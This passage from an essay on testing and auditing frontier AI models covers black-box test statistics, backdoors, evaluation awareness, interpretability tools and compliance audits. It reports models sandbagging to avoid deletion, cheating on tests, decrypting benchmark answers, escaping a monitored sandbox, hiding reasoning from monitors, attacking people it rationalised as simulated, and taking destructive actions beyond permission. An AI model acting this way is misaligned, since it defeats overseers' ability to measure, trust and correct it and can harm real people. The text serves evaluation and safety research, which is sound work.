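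The calculation is simple. Suppose each request has the same chance *p* of producing a failure, and one result doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

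If a tester sees no failures in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A product used 100 million times a day could have that failure rate and fail about 30,000 times daily. The true number might also be zero, and the test can't show which. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

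A company can tolerate 30,000 failures if they are tasteless jokes, but not if they are usable recipes for a virus.

A test without incidents shows less about an agent, because testers can do fewer runs. If Mythos 5 had completed all 43 of its hacking runs without incident, its true rate of unsanctioned behaviour could still have been about 7 percent.

Testers can also overestimate how many independent trials they have run. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, that makes 10,000 requests, but all the rewordings of a question may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent, or three million failures a day.

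More trials of the same kind make the limit tighter, but they do nothing to make the two assumptions true.

### Inputs the tester never tries

Real users do things that testers don't think of. They write in unusual mixtures of languages, paste in damaged files and carry on conversations for weeks. Testers can learn little about these cases from short English questions, however many they ask.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for failures on purpose. Suppose only one phrasing in a billion gets past a model's refusals. A tester who tried 10,000 phrasings at random would almost certainly find none that worked. But once an attacker finds one and posts it online, thousands of people can paste it in, and the failure rate in the test no longer predicts the rate in real use.

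A backdoor is even harder to find. Somebody who tampers with the training data can teach a model to behave normally until a secret phrase appears in its input. If the phrase has five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. Skilled testers do better than random guessing against ordinary refusals because they can learn from partial successes what to try next. But a nearly correct backdoor phrase may have no effect, which would leave them without such hints. Charnock and colleagues, citing Casper and colleagues, describe black-box methods as unreliable against backdoors and jailbreaks.

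### Abilities the tester doesn't bring out

A model may fail a test of dangerous ability because the tester did not bring out everything it can do. This work, called elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools and many attempts, and doing it poorly makes the model look safer than it is.

Sometimes the tests are too easy to find a model's limit. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do, and METR couldn't set the bound without more hard tasks, which take time to build. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

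Testers are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on basic prompting and public benchmarks. They rarely have time to build tools for a particular model or to repeat a test that went wrong. Outside evaluators got one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) got 10 business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, half the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. METR based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and on its own earlier findings. This may have been the best use of two weeks, but readers have to trust Anthropic's figures as well as METR's judgement.

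Refusals can hide an ability too. UK AISI has asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watches their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A tester who counted every refusal as a failed attempt would have reported a success rate of about 16 percent.

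A model may even fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have thought the model didn't know the correct ones.

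Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers a UK AISI study of cybersecurity tests. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. A score obtained this way overstates the model's skill at web research, although it reveals another skill the testers weren't measuring.

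### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), discusses the "Volkswagen problem" in AI safety tests. An AI model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without its developer intending it.

Recognition of this kind is called evaluation awareness. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model reliably follows the goals its developer intended. UK AISI reported the figure in December 2026 alongside its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

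This doesn't mean that the model misbehaves whenever it thinks it is unobserved. It may consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and it can believe it is in a test without acting differently. The figure also doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work, since a model that was just as suspicious during real work would also score 96 percent. Measuring that ability would require counting how often the model has the same suspicion while helping ordinary customers.

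The rate also depends heavily on the model and the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), which tested whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers, found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation less than 5 percent of the time. A low rate may understate awareness, however, because models don't always write down what they notice. In UK AISI tests cited by IAPS, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

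Because the model wrote down its suspicion in 96 percent of the test runs, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Discarding the suspicious runs doesn't solve this. Out of 1,000 runs, only 40 would remain, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent. The model might also have been suspicious in some of those 40 without writing it down.

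#### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Some models cheat less when they are told they are being tested. Peralice added one sentence to the start of a honeypot task: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. An evaluator whose set-up was as obvious as that sentence could miss about four-fifths of the cheating. The sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it.

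Other experiments had similar results. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. Both this experiment and peralice's measured the effect of an explicit announcement, which may be stronger than the effect of a suspicion the model forms by itself.

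There is also evidence that recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's skill at spotting tests doesn't predict whether it will act on what it spots or can control its awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise separates recognising an evaluation from saying so and from acting on it. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect for each model rather than apply a standard correction.

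Developers don't always publish measurements of how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the safety document for Mythos 5.2, criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect. In its own behavioural audits, Anthropic looked for awareness using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts, these readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A reader can't tell whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would have without that awareness.

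*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator decided it couldn't reach a conclusion. Declining was honest, but a law that requires a finding from every audit might discourage evaluators from doing so.

Besides casting doubt on good results, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the conditions of the July hacking incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers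 found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that convinces itself its victims are imaginary could do the same outside a laboratory.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the incident. The two organisations disagreed over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Good behaviour in a test is consistent with both explanations, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement.

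### What grey-box access repairs

Developers can fix several of these weaknesses without exposing the weights. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous abilities. Even the lowest gives testers far more than an ordinary customer gets, including the model's full reasoning text, a helpful-only version, the ability to switch filters on and off, and at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. Under the broader usage, full reasoning text makes it grey-box.

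**Rate limits** cap how many requests a tester can send, and lifting them is the easiest fix. If a developer allowed 500 requests a day, 10,000 trials would take up all 20 business days and leave no time to follow up on surprising answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that the commercial product's limits may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. The computing still costs money, so small evaluators may need free credits as well as permission to send more requests.

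**Versions without safeguards** make it less likely that refusals will hide an ability, but how much they help depends on which safeguards the developer removes. UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 in its sandbox with safeguards turned off, and the model still refused most of the time. A helpful-only version, which has had little or no training to refuse, would probably have made more attempts and given a better estimate of the ability. But customers use a different model, so the helpful-only version's behaviour is poor evidence of whether the released version would attack someone.

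**Full reasoning text** can reveal why a model failed, whether it suspected it was being tested and whether its answer was honest. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. A tester who saw only the outputs could have missed this. A summary of the reasoning may not be enough. *Value Leakage* cautions that a summary can omit a remark about evaluation that appears in the full text.

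However, even the full text is becoming less informative. UK AISI uses mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models UK AISI tested had managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

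**Output probabilities** belong to the next level of access in Charnock and colleagues' proposal, along with custom fine-tuning and more control over how the model picks its words. They are especially useful for measuring rare failures. Suppose that, after a particular virus request, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its answer with "Sure, first you need". A tester who could only read answers would have to send the request about 30,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. With access to the probabilities, she could calculate that chance from a single request. She would still have to check whether the rest of the answer was dangerous. The number would also apply only to that request, so it wouldn't help her find a backdoor phrase she had never tried.

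These additions carry some risk. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a competitor could use output probabilities to work out details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal safeguards can manage these risks, and that frontier companies could already offer their second level of access, partly because some have previously let outsiders fine-tune models or see output probabilities. In January 2026, though, they found no sign that any frontier company had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

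Better API access helps least when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance in every model. A tester who sees only text can't make that check. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, so that they can look for unspoken awareness and alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo is an evaluator asking for more access for evaluators, but it has a point, because more text would not reveal awareness that the model never expresses.

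## What does access to weights and internals add?

With a model's weights, an auditor can train the model further, calculate inputs that make it fail, and examine the intermediate numbers it computes. Further training has worked best so far. In a British exercise, training on one worked example per task was enough to restore abilities that researchers had taught two models to hide. Tools for interpreting a model's internal state have had more mixed results. In several experiments they did no better than clever prompting, and in some they misled investigators.

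### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient. Until then, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked almost entirely by sending queries. Drawing on existing research into attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning, they argued, among other things, that many black-box attacks are slow approximations of white-box ones. They concluded that deeper access allows "substantially more scrutiny", but they did not test this by having auditors with different access examine the same model.

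That left open whether auditors would find more. Extra access can even hurt, because auditors have deadlines and a misleading tool can use up their time, though in theory they could ignore it. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by planting a flaw in a model and giving investigators different tools to find it. The researchers know what the flaw is, so they can tell who identified it correctly.

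### What each method can answer

Suppose the auditor wants to know what lies behind the 97 percent refusal rate in the virus example.

**Gradient-based search** looks for an input that makes the model fail. The auditor picks a target, such as an answer that opens with "Sure, first you need", and starts from a virus request with filler words attached. She uses the gradient to estimate which word swaps would make that opening more likely, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, so a human tester would almost never think of it.

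Auditors without the weights can still use some of these attacks by developing them on an openly available model and trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. But if such an attack fails, the auditor doesn't know whether one developed on the closed model itself would have worked.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can alter its activations directly without changing the prompt, which researchers call a latent-space attack. A model that keeps refusing under such an attack offers stronger assurance than one that has only withstood unusual prompts. If the model complies, though, there may be no real prompt that would produce the same activations.

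**Fine-tuning** can reveal an ability the model isn't showing, as long as the training is too short to teach it. Training on 10,000 virology examples might teach the model much of the subject, while a single example can't. Fine-tuning also shows what other people could do with the model if they stole the weights or the developer let customers train it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

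**Probes** read activations. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this list and gives a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

To build a probe for deception, the auditor has the model process statements while playing an honest character and then a dishonest one. She records *h* each time and finds the values of *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups. If the model later claims not to know how to culture a virus and the probe's score is high, its internal state resembles those recorded while it played the dishonest character.

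Probes could also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match the user's politics. But an auditor can only try some classifiers, and a better one might succeed.

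**Steering** changes activations to see whether behaviour changes too. The auditor takes the average difference between the honest and dishonest activations, *v*, and adds some multiple of it while the model is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

If the model now explains how to culture the virus, the state the auditor altered probably influenced its earlier answer. A probe can't show such influence, because it only finds a pattern that accompanies lying.

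**Sparse autoencoders** break activations into parts that people can label. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each *h* from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature and each *a* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Another AI model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. For a request about a virus, the auditor might see features labelled "laboratory safety" and "refusing an unethical request". These labels are guesses, and a feature may also respond to things its label doesn't cover.

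### Weights without interpretability

People who call for white-box access often merge two claims: that auditors need the weights, and that they need interpretability.

| Method | Question | What the auditor must be able to do | Must she interpret activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | Can some input cause this failure? | Compute gradients | No |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have an ability it isn't showing? | Train the model | No |
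| Probe | Does its state resemble a known one, such as lying? | Read activations | Yes |
| Steering | Does changing that state change what it does? | Alter activations | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts seem to be active? | Read activations | Yes |

An auditor can fine-tune a model without understanding what its activations mean, and judge the result by its answers, as in an ordinary test. Someone who thinks interpretability is useless could therefore still want auditors to be able to fine-tune models. De facto white-box access would be enough, since the auditor doesn't need her own copy of the weights.

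### Looking for a planted flaw

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it and to conceal this goal. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Inspecting the model's features was one of the techniques that worked. But teams with the weights could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference. Four teams are also too few to measure how much either kind of access helps.

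Later that year, UK AISI worked with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to test a different kind of concealment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five models, three of them honest. The other two underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools was indented by four spaces instead of two. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

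A blue team had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were underperforming by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It classified one model correctly. It estimated at least a 91 percent chance that each honest model was underperforming, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each task it tried, the team trained a model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was underperforming from 25 to 96 percent. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. It trained Oak on other tasks but never on a hacking exercise, saw no improvement in Oak's hacking, and decided that Oak was probably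 honest. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points.

That increase overstated how much Oak had been underperforming, since the hidden signal raised its score by only 13 points. Honest models also improved after training, one of them by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Such an improvement therefore can't prove that a model was underperforming, but many audits don't need that proof. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help make a virus, for example, needs its best score, regardless of why the earlier one was lower.

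The blue team also tried training the models to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies had used this to recover hidden abilities, but here it recovered none. A helpful-only model may therefore perform below its ability even if it never refuses.

#### Probes that were right and wrong

The deception probes were more useful than the blue team realised. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. Their doubts were reasonable, because double negatives also produced high deception scores, including in an honest model. Oak's probes also failed a basic check, as their scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform.

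After the game, the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to both underperforming models and found suspicious features, including some related to hedging and programming errors. They then ran the same tests on the original model, which had not been trained to underperform. Its most active feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although it had not refused anything. An auditor who saw only this result could easily have accused an honest model of underperforming deliberately.

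The contest had one blue team and a handful of models, too few to give reliable error rates. It also doesn't compare black-box with white-box access, since the blue team had probes from the start. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. A model of the second kind might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then underperform elsewhere. Fine-tuning is also harder to use on open-ended research, where there may be no known correct answer to train on.

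### Interpretability against prompting

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying knowing it. One model gave health and lifestyle advice that assumed the user was a woman, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The most effective techniques included prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish. Techniques of this kind uncovered the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of the three families.

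Tools that read activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little in the activations for a tool to find.

AuditBench made the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and could make up to ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary chat.

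The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 percent. It used a helper model to write many fragments of plain text, without the usual chat format, which the model under investigation then continued. Automated prefilling reached 51.6 percent. Without the helper, these techniques did no better than chat, so the gain came largely from automation. The agent often failed to use a good tool when it had one.

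The white-box results depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest models, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty performed worst, with a success rate of 22.3 percent across all models. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour that they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

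White-box tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards government and regulation. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 of 16 with automated prefilling, which does not use the model's internals.

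An ordinary customer account may not be enough for prefilling or plain-text completion, because the tester needs an API that lets her write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format. A developer could offer both without exposing any activations, and auditors should probably ask for them early. The results may understate what white-box tools can do, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A stronger agent might have chosen better which readings to ignore.

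Prompting was also not a reliable fallback. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

#### When the model's explanation is false

Prompting works well when a model's answers reveal what the investigator is looking for. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the answers don't. They trained 720 small models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining themselves.

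| Information given to the investigator | Truthful explanations | False explanations | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Decisions and the best gradient-based tool | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |

Asking for explanations worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful, but made the predictions slightly worse when they were false. With false explanations, the best gradient-based tool improved the predictions by almost 4 points. This tool estimates how much each detail of a case, such as the car's colour, affects the decision. It was especially good at identifying which details mattered, even when the investigator couldn't work out the exact rule. Sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability tools gave no reliable benefit.

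Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision in that case. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible prediction, then

Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the amount of information about the decision that the tool provides and the other sources do not. If the model's answers already describe its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and the tool can't help. If only the white-box investigator can question the model thoroughly, an experiment could credit the tool with information that came from the questions.

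The case for white-box tools is therefore strongest when an auditor has reason to distrust a model's statements about itself. But the gain in Pando was small, and the successful tools relied on gradients. An automated research agent tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and found only modest improvements.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the flaw themselves, usually with brief extra training. Such training can leave obvious traces. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three families without unrelated conversations. This biased activations towards the secret and made white-box tools "unrealistically effective" on one family. They then added ordinary chat to the training data, ten times as much as the secret-related material.

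In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirks with four white-box techniques. Success varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder still to find when a new model learned them from another model's answers.

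An auditor of a commercial model won't know how a flaw got there, so she can't tell which of these success rates applies. She may also be unable to repeat the main tests by Szablewski and colleagues, which compared each model's activations with those of the model it came from. For that, she would need the developer to give her an earlier version as well as the one it plans to release.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, by damaging the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted the same rules again for 80 of the Pando models, using a gentler training method. The new versions were better at conversation and reasoned more like the original model. The paper also tested the logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they most resemble. The tool tended to improve more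 at revealing a model's rule when the model's general abilities had recovered more. Some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando may therefore be due to the test models, though a correlation can't prove it.

Wang and colleagues then trained 163 models with biases in medical decisions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. An AI investigator could question each model and read its reasoning, with or without one of three white-box tools. All three helped the investigator identify the racial bias. For a bias about age, steering lowered the investigator's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without white-box tools, the investigator did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

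#### Flaws that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for strange behaviour that models already had, instead of planting flaws in them. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model said that a short piece of code would produce random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts. The misleading names had apparently caused the error.

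The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI investigator to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. The investigator could read the conversation, and in some trials it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for AI investigators from three companies, and also when another AI spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

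Karvonen and colleagues had reason to want a better result, since several of them helped develop the tools. They think planted flaws are easier to find because these flaws put something out of place in the activations. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the random-number example, "max" and "min" were already visible, and the investigator needed to know whether they had caused the error. The plain-language tool's output included an explicit statement of such a cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

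This is the strongest evidence against relying on current interpretability tools, but it has limits. The researchers did not allow steering, because changing the model's state would have come close to running the experiment that the investigator was supposed to predict. They also chose behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain. An auditor can test such an explanation by changing the prompt herself, which requires only black-box access, and a full investigation cost only $1 to $2 in API fees. She needs interpretability more when no such experiment is available, such as when a model may have recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases too, but they didn't test them.

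### Interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports

Anthropic already uses interpretability on harder questions like these. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was "aware" at the time that it was overstepping.

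A transcript alone might support the more innocent explanation that the model misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding but might do little for a model that already represents the action as forbidden. Still, calling the model "aware" is an interpretation, because the tools detect activity that resembles its representation of breaking a rule, and that activity might also appear when the model is considering whether a rule applies.

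The system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, contained similar findings. *Section 4a*, an online summary of its alignment tests, describes internal signs of rule violation and concealment when the model took forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them.

*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Anthropic also steered the model using patterns associated with emotions. Adding positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and adding negative ones made them less common. This is better evidence than reading activations, because Anthropic changed something inside the model and saw its behavior change. The summary also warns that a tool for turning activations into sentences may produce fabricated output. Anthropic gave more weight to the tool's output when the same concept appeared at several points in a text, but a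 tool with a consistent bias could make the same mistake at each point.

Karvonen and colleagues observe that developers hedge most interpretability findings of this sort in system cards, because nobody knows the right answer to check them against. An auditor should be at least as careful. If a probe suggests that a model is hiding knowledge about viruses, she could fine-tune the model on a virology question and see whether it improves. An improvement would give her a result that doesn't depend on the probe. Without one, she should report the suspicion only alongside the probe's known false alarms.

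Outsiders also need access to a model's internals to check what developers say about those internals. An auditor with only an API can't tell how good Anthropic's signal for breaking a rule is. With the activations, she could see how strong the signal is when the model is writing a crime novel or explaining the law on burglary. If it is just as strong there, it is little evidence about the model's own conduct. But even with the weights, she couldn't tell how many signals the company tried before choosing which to publish.

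## What must a compliance auditor see besides the model?

A compliance auditor needs access to records and people as well as the model. She can test whether a model refuses requests for help making a virus by sending it some. But developers also promise to test models before release, have particular executives approve the release, guard the weights and control how their own staff use the models. The weights don't show who tested the model, when, or who signed off, so an auditor with full white-box access but no documents could check almost none of these promises.

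A compliance auditor with only API access can catch a developer breaking a promise about how its product behaves, but can't show that the developer followed the rest of its safety framework.

### Following one promise through the records

Suppose the developer in the virus example promised to run its biological tests on every new model before release, and to have its head of safety approve the results. It released the model on 10 May.

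The auditor first asks for the test logs, which show that the model refused 99.2 percent of the test requests when engineers ran the tests on 3 May. She reruns some of the tests on the same version and gets a similar result. Then she compares that version with the one on sale and finds that they differ, because engineers trained the model for two more days after the tests so that it would stop refusing harmless medical questions. The released version refuses only 97 percent of the test requests.

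So the company ran its tests before release, but on a different model. The approval record shows that the head of safety signed on 9 May. To find out whether the head of safety knew about the extra training, the auditor has to read emails and interview him and the engineers. She could have measured the 97 percent through an API, but she could not have learned from the API how it came about or whether the company would make the same mistake again.

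Records can be wrong or written after the fact, so the auditor compares records that different people produced. If the company says it ran tests on 3 May, its computing records should show that its machines were running them that day. An engineer might remember that a manager filled in the release checklist a week late.

To check a developer's security promises, an auditor needs the list of employees who can access the model's weights, the logs of who copied them, and the results of hired hackers' attempts to steal them. She can't tell from a copy of the weights who else has one. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

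To check how a company uses its models internally, an auditor needs a list of those models, including unreleased ones, and records of what they did and what they had permission to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of this kind.

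### Auditing the whole company

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues defines "frontier AI auditing" as a third party verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards can come from laws, the company's own policies or industry best practice, but a compliance audit uses only the first two.

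These audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, the auditor would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Examining the hardware could reveal a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned, because the run would still use a lot of computing power.

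Brundage and colleagues describe four ways that a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The company changes something after the audit, such as a filter's threshold or the tools a model can use.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when an agent program splits it into many small steps.
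- The company protects its public API well and its weights badly.

More tests of the public product would not fix any of these errors. Fixing even the third requires testing the combinations the company uses, and the auditor has to learn what those are.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

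| Level | Duration | Access to models and systems | Access to the company | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
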